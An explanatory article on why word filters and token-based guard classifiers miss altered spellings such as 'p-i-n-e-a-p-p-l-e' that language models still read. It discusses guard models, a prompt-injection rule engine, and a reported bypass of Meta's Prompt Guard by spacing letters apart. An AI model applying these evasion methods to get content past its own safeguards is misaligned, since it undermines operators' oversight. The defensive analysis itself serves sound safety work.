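# Why word filters and token-based classifiers miss altered text that language models can still read

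## How text reaches a filter and a language model

A content filter is a program that inspects text and decides whether to let it through. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Companies that build services on these models put filters around them to keep certain subjects out of the conversation. The simplest kind is an exact-match filter, which flags any text that contains a listed string or pattern. A classifier is a trained model that gives a text a score, such as the probability that it breaks a rule. A guard model is a classifier or language model that checks what goes into or comes out of another model, called the protected model.

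A filter can miss a word that the language model behind it can read. Suppose the operator of a recipe service does not want it to discuss pineapple or ham, and a customer types "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e". Any person can read that, and a capable language model often can too, but an exact-match filter with "pineapple" on its list misses it. The conversions the text goes through before it reaches each program explain why.

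### From characters to vectors

Computers store text as numbers. The Unicode standard gives each character a code point, which the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines as any whole number from 0 to 10FFFF in base 16 (1,114,111 in decimal). The code points for "pineapple" are 112, 105, 110, 101, 97, 112, 112, 108, 101, and an exact-match filter looks for those nine numbers in an unbroken row. The hyphen has the code point 45, so "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" is a run of seventeen code points that starts 112, 45, 105, 45. The nine letters are still in order, but a hyphen separates each from the next, so the filter finds no match.

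Most systems store code points as bytes using a scheme called UTF-8. English letters and the hyphen take one byte each, so every character in the pineapple examples is one byte. Most other characters take more.

Most language models compute with tokens rather than code points. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each often a word or part of one, and replaces each token with a number. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows the company's tokeniser turning "tiktoken is great!" into the six numbers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0, which stand for "t", "ikt", "oken", " is", " great" and "!". The space before a word is part of that word's token. A word at the very start of a message can therefore get a different number from the same word in the middle of a sentence, so a filter that blocks a word by one token number can miss some uses of it.

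These numbers are only labels, so it doesn't matter that 2212 is larger than 382. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table *E*, which has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of values learned during training. If the token at position *i* has the number *t*ᵢ, the model starts from the vector *x*ᵢ = *E*[*t*ᵢ]. Each layer then updates every vector with information from the others in the text. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a guard built on a small language model, the last layer outputs a vector of 1,024 values at each position.

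The lookup removes information about spelling. The number for "apple" doesn't show that the word has two p's, so a model that can spell "apple" must have learned the spelling in training.

### Byte-pair encoding

How does a tokeniser decide where to cut? The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a technique for compressing data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to language. Translation models of the time had a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 words and could do little with a name or a compound outside it. Byte-pair encoding keeps common words whole and builds rare ones out of smaller pieces. (WordPiece and Unigram, two other widespread tokenisers, choose their pieces by different rules.)

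The method has a learning stage and a use stage. In the learning stage, the program splits a sample of text into single characters or bytes, counts how often each neighbouring pair occurs, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats the counting and merging until it has made a set number of merges, which is the only thing the designer chooses.

Suppose the sample for an invented tokeniser contains "apple" five times, "pineapple" twice and "pine" twice (the recipes use pine nuts). The letters a to z have the token numbers 1 to 26, the hyphen has 27 and the space 28. Where two pairs tie, the program takes the one it meets first, reading the words in the order just given. Seven merges produce this table:

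| Order | Pair | Times in sample | New token | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + p | 7 | ap | 29 |
| 2 | ap + p | 7 | app | 30 |
| 3 | app + l | 7 | appl | 31 |
| 4 | appl + e | 7 | apple | 32 |
| 5 | p + i | 4 | pi | 33 |
| 6 | pi + n | 4 | pin | 34 |
| 7 | pin + e | 4 | pine | 35 |

An eighth merge would have joined "pine" to "apple" and made the whole word one token.

To cut a new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Pineapple" in lower case starts as nine letters. Merges 1 to 4 join the last five into "apple" (token 32), and merges 5 to 7 join the first four into "pine" (token 35). The same procedure also works on words that were not in the sample. In an example from Sennrich et al., a tokeniser that has learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" cuts the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

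With "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" the procedure stalls at once. Merge 1 needs an "a" with a "p" directly after it, and here a hyphen follows the "a". Merge 5 needs "p" and then "i", and again a hyphen is in the way. The remaining merges all depend on the output of these two, so none of them applies, and the tokeniser returns every character separately:

| String | Tokens |
|---|---|
| pineapple | 35, 32 |
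| p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e | 16, 27, 9, 27, 14, 27, 5, 27, 1, 27, 16, 27, 16, 27, 12, 27, 5 |

The two sequences have no token in common. A commercial tokeniser has far more merges (Sennrich and his co-authors used 59,500 in one of their systems) and may well include one that joins a hyphen to a letter, so it could produce fewer than seventeen tokens. It still could not produce a token for "pine" or "apple", because neither string occurs in the hyphenated text.

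Tokens can also change while the string stays the same. The invented vocabulary contains enough pieces to spell "pine" in four ways (p-i-n-e as single letters, or starting with "pi", "pin" or "pine") and "apple" in five, which makes twenty token sequences for "pineapple". The tokeniser produces only one of them, the canonical tokenisation. The other nineteen are non-canonical, and the number of non-canonical sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text. OpenAI's tokeniser documentation notes that the encoding is reversible, so all twenty sequences decode to the same nine letters. A filter that works on the decoded string therefore treats them all the same, while one that searches for token 35 followed by token 32 misses the nineteen non-canonical sequences.

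A language model can recover the sense of a text without the tokens that normally carry it, even though it was trained almost entirely on canonical sequences. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this on three open models trained to follow instructions, each with about seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). They ran twenty benchmarks with the questions cut at random places, and again with the questions cut into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept on average 93.4% of its normal performance with random cuts and 90.8% with single characters. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct lost more, keeping 73.1% and 62.0%. In these tests the letters stayed next to each other, with no hyphens inserted, so the results support only part of the pineapple example.

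### Where filters sit

A recipe service can check for its two words at several points. The earliest check is on the raw string, before tokenisation. Exact-match filters usually run at this point because searching a string takes almost no time and needs no trained model.

The text can next be checked after tokenisation. A neural network classifier has to work on tokens because, like the protected model, it computes with vectors. This check can run without delaying the conversation. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard that receives the customer's prompt at the same time as the protected model. The surrounding software stops the exchange if the guard flags a problem.

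Filters can also check the model's reply, which gives the operator a second chance to catch what the input filter missed. A model that can read "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e" may well answer with a recipe that contains "pineapple" spelled normally. Most services show a reply while the model is still writing it, which makes the check hard to time. *SentGuard* (2026) compares the options. Checking after every token reacts fastest but requires one guard call per token and often judges an unfinished fragment ("ham", when the next piece is "burger"). Checking the finished reply uses all the context but comes too late to stop anything already on the screen. *SentGuard* itself checks each sentence and displays only those that pass.

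Some replies can't be judged without the prompt. "Yes, put two rings of it on the pizza" contains neither blocked word, and a reader needs the preceding question to know what "it" is. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that judges the reply together with the prompt. Human testers then found serious gaps about half as often per attempt, but the new system used about 50% more compute.

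A guard can also use the protected model's internal computations. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that classifies the vectors the protected model already computes, so one pass through the model yields both the next token and a risk score. Unlike most filters, such a guard starts from the same tokens as the protected model and from what the model has computed from them.

### Why the filter is usually smaller

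A filter has to run on every message, including the great majority that break no rule, so it adds computation to every conversation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to the computing bill, which made the system hard to deploy widely. They addressed this by running two classifiers in sequence. The first checks every exchange and uses about a third as much computation per exchange as the second. The second is better, but it checks only the exchanges the first one flags, about 10% of the traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the pair uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of that total, so it is the one that most needs to be small.

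A guard's speed matters as much as its cost. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a guard for AI agents in commercial use, was designed to finish nine out of ten calls in under 100 milliseconds. It uses a model with only a few billion parameters active at a time, and its median times were 19 to 25 milliseconds, not counting the network. Many guards are smaller still. *HaloGuard 2.0* is built on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the Qwen Team's guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion.

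A small guard model can judge prompts almost as well as a larger one. On seven English benchmarks for this task, the Qwen Team's 0.6-billion-parameter guard averaged 88.1 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, against 90.0 for the 8-billion version. Both averages use whichever of the guard's two strictness settings did better on each benchmark, which raises them somewhat. These scores measure how well a guard judges the content of harmful and harmless requests, not whether so small a model can also piece together a word with hyphens all through it. The protected model is usually much larger, so there is reason to expect it to do better at that.

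The filter often has its own tokeniser. A guard model uses the tokeniser of the language model it was built from, which may come from a different company or generation than the protected model. In OpenAI's comparison of its own encodings, two older ones split "antidisestablishmentarianism" into five pieces and keep "establishment" whole. A later one produces six pieces, splitting "establishment" into "establish" and "ment". The newest also produces six, but splits "establishment" into "est" and "ablishment". All four encodings share the piece "ant", but its number is 415 in the two older ones, 519 in the next and 493 in the newest. A list of forbidden token numbers made for one model therefore won't work for a model with a different encoding.

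*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to estimate, partway through a reply, whether the reply will turn harmful. The training labels are attached to token positions, so they no longer line up when the guard is moved to a model family with a different tokeniser. The paper works around this by converting the tokens back into text and attaching the labels to stretches of text.

Vocabularies also differ in their control tokens, reserved tokens that mark where a turn, a role or a tool result begins or ends.

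### Misses and false alarms

Fix one protected model, one filter and one blocked word. Let *R* be the set of strings that the protected model reads as the blocked word, and let *D* be the set of strings that the filter flags. The operator would like the two sets to be equal. Strings in *R* but not in *D* are misses: the filter lets them through and the model understands them. Strings in *D* but not in *R* are false alarms. With an exact-match filter that searches for "pineapple" and "ham" anywhere in the text, and a protected model good enough to read through hyphens, the recipe service gets all four possible outcomes:

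| String | In *R* | In *D* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| pineapple salsa | yes | yes | correct block |
| p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e salsa | yes | no | miss |
| graham cracker crust | no | yes | false alarm |
| apple tart | no | no | correct pass |

The third string trips the filter because "graham" ends in "ham".

"Reads as" is a little imprecise, but a test could define it. We could show the model the string, ask which ingredient the customer means, and count the string in *R* if the model's answer is right in, say, nine trials out of ten. That threshold is arbitrary, and the answer may depend on the words around the string. *R* also contains strings like "ananas", the French and German word for pineapple, but those pose a problem of vocabulary rather than spelling.

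The test shows that *R* is a property of the protected model, not of the text. If the operator switches to a stronger model without changing the filter, *D* stays the same but *R* may grow, and every string that enters *R* without being in *D* is a new miss. Work by Zheng and colleagues suggests this can happen. Of their three models, the ones with higher ordinary accuracy also lost less accuracy when the text was cut in unusual places. Three models is a small sample, but it would be surprising if models that read ordinary text better were worse at reading text cut this way.

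An operator can enlarge *D* by normalising text (rewriting it into a standard form before the check), lowering the score at which a classifier raises a flag, or running several filters and blocking whatever any of them flags. Each method catches more of *R* but also tends to block harmless strings. Even a small rate of unwanted blocks adds up. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.05%. For a service with a million messages a day, that would reduce refusals from 3,800 to 500 a day, most of them presumably to people who had asked for nothing forbidden.

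## Filters that look for exact strings

The simplest exact-match filter is a list of words. To look for "ham", the program lines the word up with the start of the message and compares one character at a time. If all three characters match, it flags the message. At the first mismatch, it moves the word one character to the right and starts comparing again.

If "pineapple" is on the list and a customer types "pine-apple", the filter finds no match after six comparisons. The message has ten characters, so the nine-letter word could start only at the first or second. Starting at the first, the program matches p, i, n and e, then fails when it compares "a" with the hyphen. Starting at the second, it fails when it compares "p" with "i". The program can't skip the hyphen and continue, and it doesn't count a partial match.

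Searching for each word separately would be slow with a long list. Filters can instead combine the list into one machine that goes through the message once and tracks how much of each word it has matched. For "ham", the machine needs only a count from 0 to 3. An "h" sets the count to 1, an "a" directly after it raises the count to 2, and an "m" directly after that raises it to 3, which is a match. Any other character, including a hyphen, resets the count to 0.

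Regular expressions let the operator cover several strings with one pattern. Most characters in a pattern stand for themselves, but a few have special meanings. A question mark makes the character before it optional, so `hams?` matches "ham" and "hams". Square brackets match any one of the characters inside them, so `[hj]am` matches "ham" and "jam". `\b` marks a word boundary, the point where a letter or digit meets a space, a punctuation mark, or the start or end of the text. The pattern `\bham\b` therefore flags "ham sandwich" but not "graham cracker".

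### Counting the altered spellings

How many entries would a plain list need to cover every way of putting separators into a word? A word of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps. If there are *k* possible separators, each gap can hold one of them or nothing, which makes *k* + 1 choices. The choice in one gap doesn't affect the others, so the numbers multiply:

number of spellings = (*k* + 1)^(*n* − 1)

If each gap between letters can be empty or hold one of five separators (hyphen, full stop, colon, comma or space), "ham", with two gaps, has 6² = 36 spellings. "Pineapple", with eight gaps, has 6⁸ = 1,679,616, including the ordinary one. Listing them all would take about 26 million characters. If each gap could hold up to two separators, there would be 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 choices per gap and more than 852 billion spellings of "pineapple".

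A regular expression can cover all these spellings without listing them. For "ham" the pattern is `h[-.:, ]?a[-.:, ]?m`, which allows one optional separator in each gap. The same kind of pattern for "pineapple" is 73 characters long and covers all 1,679,616 spellings. Replacing each question mark with an asterisk, which allows any number of separators, including none, covers an unlimited number of spellings at the same length. The machine hardly changes, except that a separator now leaves the count where it is instead of setting it back to 0.

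So the number of variants does not defeat the filter by itself. The pattern still fails on any character its author left out of the brackets, and Unicode has a great many. An operator can avoid this by treating every non-letter character as a separator.

### What the wider pattern costs

A pattern that ignores spaces produces false matches in ordinary text. It matches "ham" in "wash a mug", because the "h" ends the first word, "a" is the second, and "m" starts the third. It also matches "ham" in "with a mixer". This makes the pattern impractical for a recipe service, since it would block every recipe that contains that phrase.

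The operator could drop the space from the list of separators, but then "h a m" gets through. Word boundaries at both ends work better. In "wash a mug" the "h" has a letter directly before it, so no match can start there. The boundaries have a price of their own, since the pattern no longer flags "hams". Here is how four patterns treat the same five strings:

| Pattern | ham | hams | graham | h-a-m | wash a mug |
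|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ham` | flag | flag | flag | pass | pass |
| `\bham\b` | flag | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `h[-.:, ]*a[-.:, ]*m` | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| `\bh[-.:, ]*a[-.:, ]*m\b` | flag | pass | pass | flag | pass |

The last pattern does best here, and adding an optional "s" would let it match the plural too. But word boundaries don't prevent every false match. The wider pattern for "pineapple" flags "Serve on boards of pine, apple or oak" because "pine, apple" starts and ends at word boundaries and has only separators between the two words.

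Accidental matches are much rarer for long words than for short ones. If letters were random, a given run of three would spell "ham" once in 17,576 times, and a given run of nine would spell "pineapple" once in about 5.4 trillion. English letters aren't random, so the true rates differ, but the gap is so large that the conclusion still holds. An operator can therefore use a much looser pattern for "pineapple" than for "ham".

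### The Scunthorpe problem

Even when a filter doesn't ignore separators, it can find a short string inside a longer word. In April 1996, RISKS Digest (1996), an email newsletter about the dangers of computer systems, carried an item headed "AOL censors British town's name!" The internet provider AOL rejected sign-ups that contained certain vulgar words, and the second to fifth letters of Scunthorpe spell one of them, so people who lived there could not open an account. According to Tedium (2016), customer support told one resident that, for sign-in purposes, his town was now called Sconthorpe. Three days after the first item, a reader wrote to RISKS Digest that the new spelling contained the equivalent French vulgarity.

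Programmers now call this kind of false alarm the Scunthorpe problem. Two years after AOL's trouble, a filter at InterNIC, which then registered internet addresses, stopped a man from registering shitakemushrooms.com. Filters that replace words can also garble text. In 2001 Yahoo's email service guarded against malicious code by changing "eval", a programming command, to "review", so "medieval" became "medireview".

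A word boundary would have prevented all three of these mistakes, but it doesn't help when the blocked string is a whole word with a harmless meaning. In 2018 the website of the American grocer Publix flagged the middle word of "summa cum laude" in an order for a graduation cake. The customer explained the phrase in the special instructions and still got a cake that read "Summa --- Laude". According to Daily Dot's *Hungry Jack’s App Flagged the World’s Most Common Surname as Inappropriate*, an Australian burger chain's app told a customer named Wang to remove the inappropriate language from the surname box. That story rests on a screenshot from Reddit, and the company had not responded, but a whole-word match on a slang term would produce this message.

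The usual repair is an allow list, a second list of words that the filter must ignore. For "ham", it would start with graham, hamburger, champagne and chamomile. In 2008, the free wireless network in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name because its filter compared sounds as well as letters, and the first syllable sounded like a swear word. The town added its name to the allow list. But somebody has to run into each false alarm before anyone can add the word to the list.

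A filter can produce both false alarms and misses on the same word. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a *Guardian* report from May 2020, when the British government adviser Dominic Cummings had dominated the news for almost a week. Twitter's pornography filter kept his name off the list of trending topics, while the misspellings #cummnings, #dominiccummigs and #sackcummimgs appeared on it. All three contain "cumm" but not "cumming", so the blocked string was probably "cumming". In the terms of the previous section, the correctly spelled surname was in *D* and not in *R*. If Twitter had wanted to block his name, the misspellings would have been misses, because readers understood them.

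### Near matches and edit distance

Separator patterns don't help when a letter is missing or wrong, as in "pinapple". To catch these misspellings, a filter can measure the edit distance between a word in the message and a word on the list. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

A program computes the distance by filling in a table. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* letters of one word and the first *j* letters of the other. Turning *i* letters into nothing takes *i* deletions, and building *j* letters from nothing takes *j* insertions, which gives the first column and the first row. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

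*d*(*i*, *j*) = the smallest of *d*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *d*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1 and *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*

Here *c* is 0 if the two letters at that point are the same and 1 if they differ. For "ham" and "lamb" the table comes out like this:

| | (none) | l | a | m | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| h | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| m | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

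The bottom right cell holds the answer, 2: substitute "l" for "h", then add "b".

A filter that flags everything within one edit of "pineapple" catches "pinapple", "pineaple" and "pine-apple", and few if any other English words are that close. The same rule for "ham" flags jam, yam, ram, hat, him and am. At two edits it also flags lamb, clam, rum and oat, which would block a good part of the recipe service's cookbook. Short words cause more false matches because a larger share of the possible strings of the same length are close to them, and many of those strings are ordinary English words. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, 76 are within one substitution of "ham" (counting "ham" itself), or one in 231. For "pineapple" the figure is 226 out of 5.4 trillion nine-letter strings, or one in 24 billion.

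One remedy is to allow more edits in longer words, with none for three letters and perhaps two for nine. The filter would then miss every altered spelling of "ham". It would also miss "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e", which is eight insertions away from "pineapple". A limit loose enough to catch that spelling would also block "apple", which is only four deletions away from "pineapple".

An operator could count only changes to letters and ignore inserted separators, which gives the hyphenated word a distance of 0. But if the filter allows no other edits, it is equivalent to the wide pattern described earlier. If it ignores spaces too, it again flags "wash a mug" by mistake.

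### Disguised words in email spam

Email filters had this problem about twenty years before chatbots. Around 2000, many mail systems blocked messages that contained the names of heavily advertised drugs, so senders replaced letters in the names with digits or put punctuation in the middle. People could still read the advertisements. When administrators added the new spellings to their lists, senders made up more.

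Stricter lists blocked more ordinary mail. In February 2003, a new spam filter at the House of Commons blocked emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which Members of Parliament were debating, as well as emails in Welsh. In 2004, the Horniman Museum in London was losing mail because filters apparently took its name for a disguised form of "horny man". That same year, a Scottish software specialist named Craig Cockburn had trouble with filters at work, because "specialist" contains the drug name Cialis, and with Hotmail, because of his surname. Hotmail first advised him to spell his surname with a zero in place of the "o", the same kind of substitution spammers were using, but later lifted the ban.

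AOL had given its customer in Scunthorpe the same kind of advice, and Daily Dot still suggests that people with blocked surnames try adding a full stop or a space. Honest users who have no other way to fix a false alarm learn to write in ways the filter misses.

Filter designers responded by scoring messages on many rules, so that one suspicious word would no longer get a legitimate email marked as spam. SpamAssassin, a free filter released in 2001, runs a large set of rules on each message. Each matching rule adds or subtracts points, and the filter marks the message as spam only when the total passes a threshold. Some of its rules match altered spellings of a drug's name but not the normal spelling, on the reasoning that a doctor writing to a patient has no reason to disguise it.

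In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a spam filter that learns from mail its user has already sorted. For each word, it estimates how likely a message containing that word is to be spam. Graham observed that a disguised spelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the plain one, since hardly any legitimate mail contains it. But this works only if the spelling has appeared in the sorted mail, and with 1,679,616 ways of writing "pineapple", a sender doesn't have to use the same one twice. Spammers also added innocent words to their messages to lower the score, and later put the text into images, which text filters can't search.

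### A rule layer in 2026

Pattern lists are still used in front of language models. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) examines one in unusual detail. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools such as databases. The two researchers built the defence, CASCADE, which looks for prompt injection, or text that tries to make a model follow somebody else's instructions instead of the operator's. The current version of the paper, based on a new run on 29 August, corrects the results first published in April 2026, which had presented the rule engine's score as that of the whole system.

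The rule engine has 93 regular expressions in seven groups, the largest of which has 19 patterns for direct attempts to override instructions. The engine first decodes text in several common encodings, then makes four views of each input: the original, a normalised version, one with repeated characters compressed and one in lower case. Every pattern runs on every view, for a total of 372 checks per input. If the engine were adapted to recipes, the lower-case view would catch "HAM" and the compressed view should catch "haaam". The description mentions no view that removes separators, so catching "h-a-m" would depend on whether a pattern allowed for hyphens.

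Matches and 50 signal terms contribute to a risk score from 0 to 100. The engine also looks for command words such as "override", sensitive words such as "password" and words about rules such as "policy", and uses them to label the input as a direct injection, an indirect one, both or neither. Everyday work words like "debug" and "explain" cancel weak signals. The engine flags an input if its label is anything but "neither" or its score is above 50.

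The test set had 5,000 records, of which 3,479 were malicious and 1,521 harmless. The engine flagged 2,124 of the malicious records and 92 of the harmless ones, for a detection rate of 61.05% and a false-positive rate of 6.05%. The first figure flatters it. About two thirds of the records consist of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and each of the four malicious wrappers contains an attack marker of its own. On distinct texts without a wrapper, the engine caught fewer than half:

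| Test texts | Number | Malicious texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 5,000 | 61.05% | 6.05% |
| Distinct texts without a wrapper | 1,255 | 43.48% | 6.01% |

Even the lower figure comes from data the researchers had while they were developing the system, so new attacks might well get past it more often. The engine caught 91.5% of attempts to extract data but only 52.5% of what the test set labels "semantic attacks". The test set doesn't define these labels, but a higher rate for data extraction would make sense if those attempts tend to name the data they target, while other attacks can be worded more freely.

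With a false-positive rate of 6.05%, a larger share of flags would also be false alarms in real traffic than in the test, because nearly 70% of the test records were malicious and most real traffic is not. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages were attacks, the engine would flag about 610 of them and about 5,990 harmless messages at the measured rates, so roughly one flag in eleven would be right.

Looser rules flag much more harmless text. The full CASCADE system contained a different rule module from the one with 93 audited patterns. That module flagged 83.5% of the malicious records and 52.7% of the harmless ones, and most of the work in the later stages was clearing harmless text. Another component checked for words such as "password" and "token". In the run without a language model as reviewer, it blocked 27 requests, 23 of them harmless, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

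### What exact matching still does well

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured the rule engine at a median of 0.63 milliseconds per request on a laptop, compared with 11.59 milliseconds for the full system without a language model. When a language model reviewed a request, the average rose to about 2.5 seconds. A filter this fast can run on every message, with slower checks to catch what it misses. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns this way, alongside a trained classifier in the first of three layers of defence.

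An exact-string filter is also predictable. The CASCADE test set contained 1,120 groups of identical texts, and the rule engine made the same decision on every copy within a group. The full system without a reviewer gave identical texts different outcomes in 13 groups, because its thresholds changed after the first requests of the run. When a language model was added as reviewer, it reviewed every copy in 360 groups and gave inconsistent verdicts in 23 of them. If a pattern wrongly blocks "graham crackers", the operator can find the pattern, correct it and know how the filter will treat the phrase next time.

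Exact matching works very well on strings whose form is known in advance. To check their own test set, the two researchers tried a rule that flagged records only if they began with one of the four malicious wrappers. It caught 72.8% of the malicious records with no false alarms, outperforming all 93 patterns. Such predictable openings are a defect in the test set, but they are useful for detecting access keys, which often have a fixed prefix and format. A server accepts a key only in its exact form, so the filter has no alternative spellings to miss unless someone alters the key in transit and restores it afterwards.

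## Classifiers that score tokens

A word list gives a yes or a no, while a classifier adds up evidence from all the tokens in a text and turns the total into a probability. It can therefore flag a message even if no single word is decisive. It learns from labelled examples how much each token should count. If an altered word reaches the classifier as different tokens, the total no longer includes what the classifier learned about the usual token.

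### A sum of weights

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier of this kind. Each token *t* has a weight *w*ₜ, and the classifier has a bias *b*, which is the score of an empty text. If token *t* occurs *n*ₜ times, the score *z* and the probability *p* are

*z* = *b* + the sum of *w*ₜ*n*ₜ over all tokens

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The second formula converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and higher scores give probabilities closer to 1.

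Suppose the recipe service trains such a classifier to detect pineapple, and its tokeniser has a single token for the whole word. The bias is −2, and the weights are 4 for "pineapple", 0.1 for each single-letter token, and 0 for the hyphen.

| Text | Score *z* | Probability *p* |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | −2 | 0.12 |
| pineapple | −2 + 4 = 2 | 0.88 |
| p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e | −2 + 9 × 0.1 = −1.1 | 0.25 |

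With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the intact word and misses the hyphenated one.

The operator could lower the threshold to 0.2, which would catch the hyphenated word but also any other text with seven or more single letters, such as "a-v-o-c-a-d-o". Raising each letter's weight to 0.23 has the same drawback, since "a-r-t-i-c-h-o-k-e" also has nine letters and would get the same score. Even a separate weight for every letter wouldn't be enough, because the sum ignores the order of the letters, so "p-e-a-c-h" and "c-h-e-a-p" always get the same score.

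### Why training barely changes the rare pieces

During training, the program scores an example, compares the result with the label and corrects the weights. Let *y* be 1 if the text is about pineapple and 0 if it isn't. The standard correction for logistic regression is

new *w*ₜ = old *w*ₜ − *η*(*p* − *y*)*n*ₜ

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the steps. Take *η* = 0.1, a bias of −2 and a weight of 0 for every token. The first example is "pineapple salsa", with the label 1. The classifier gives it a probability of 0.12, so the weight of "pineapple" rises by 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.088. Further examples raise it more, in smaller and smaller steps as the probability approaches 1.

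A token that doesn't occur in the example has *n*ₜ = 0, so its weight doesn't change. The classifier therefore learns nothing about the nine separate letters from a thousand recipes that contain "pineapple".

Single letters appear in ordinary recipes, as in "vitamin C" or "method B", both with and without pineapple. The pineapple recipes push the letters' weights up and the others push them down, so the weights end up close to 0.

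Neural classifiers have the same problem with their lookup tables. A training example corrects only the rows of the tokens it contains. The layers above the table change with every example, so a rare token's score can still shift, but not because the classifier has learned what the token means.

Meta's first Prompt Guard, a small guard model, offers some evidence. According to the *Prompt-Guard-86M* model card, Meta fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual model from Microsoft, by training it further on labelled examples so that it sorts text into benign, injection and jailbreak (an attempt to override a model's safety rules). The model has 86 million parameters in its layers and 192 million in its lookup table. More than two thirds of its parameters are therefore in the table's rows, and a training example can correct a row only if it contains that row's token.

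According to SC World's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, researchers at the security company Robust Intelligence compared the model token by token before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had changed words such as "poem" and "news" a lot, but single English letters very little. In July 2024 the researchers reported that detection of 450 malicious prompts fell from 100% to 0.2% when the letters were spaced apart. The comparison is consistent with the arithmetic above, but it doesn't separate the effect of the lookup table from that of the layers above it. Meta's own test on unfamiliar jailbreaks, in which the classifier caught 97.5%, did not reveal the weakness, though Meta did warn in the model card that the classifier was "not immune to adaptive attacks". The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*, an entry in its AI incident register,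 lists the case as a hazard and mentions no actual harm.

### Where context helps

Even the toy classifier can use the words around an altered word. If "core" has a weight of 0.6, "rings" has a weight of 0.8, and the other surrounding words have a weight of 0, then "Core the p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e and cut it into rings" scores −1.1 + 1.4 = 0.3. That is a probability of 0.57, so the classifier flags it. "Core the apple and fry the onion rings" scores −0.6, a probability of 0.35, and passes.

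But the toy classifier gives each token the same weight wherever it occurs. A customer who asks for a "hem and cheese sandwich" almost certainly wants ham, while the hem of an apron has nothing to do with food. Logistic regression on single tokens must give "hem" the same weight in both cases.

Most neural classifiers update the token vectors through several layers, then combine them into one summary vector *h*. The last step resembles the toy classifier, with *z* = *b* + *w* · *h*, but *h* depends on the order of the tokens and on how they combine. Such a classifier can give "hem" a different effect next to "cheese", and it can tell "p-e-a-c-h" from "c-h-e-a-p". It could also learn to join separate letters into a word if its training included enough examples. When the whole message is "p-i-n-e-a-p-p-l-e?", there are no surrounding words to help, so the classifier depends entirely on having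 learned to join letters.

### WordPiece and Unigram

The tokeniser also affects how much of an altered word survives. Byte-pair encoding applies its merges in the order it learned them, but many classifiers use one of two other methods.

WordPiece is the tokeniser of BERT, a Google language model that many developers have turned into classifiers. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes its two steps. The tokeniser first splits the text at spaces and punctuation marks. Within each word, it then finds the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the beginning, cuts it off and repeats the search on the rest. For example, "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son". The two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word, so "son" and "##son" are different tokens with different rows in the lookup table.

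Longest-match tokenisation can also fail partway through a word. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the vocabulary has tokens that continue a word with "b", "c" or "dz", but not with "d" alone. The tokeniser splits "abcdz" into "a", "b", "c" and "dz". It has no token for the final "d" in "abcd", so it replaces the whole string with a single "unknown" token.

Unigram compares whole segmentations instead of working from left to right. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, introduced it for machine translation. In the learning stage, the program starts with a large vocabulary of characters and frequent strings and estimates a probability for each. It then drops the pieces that contribute least to explaining the training text, perhaps a fifth of them, and repeats this until the vocabulary is small enough. Single characters always stay. To cut a new text, it multiplies the probabilities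 of the pieces,

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ) = *p*(*x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₘ)

and chooses the segmentation with the highest product.

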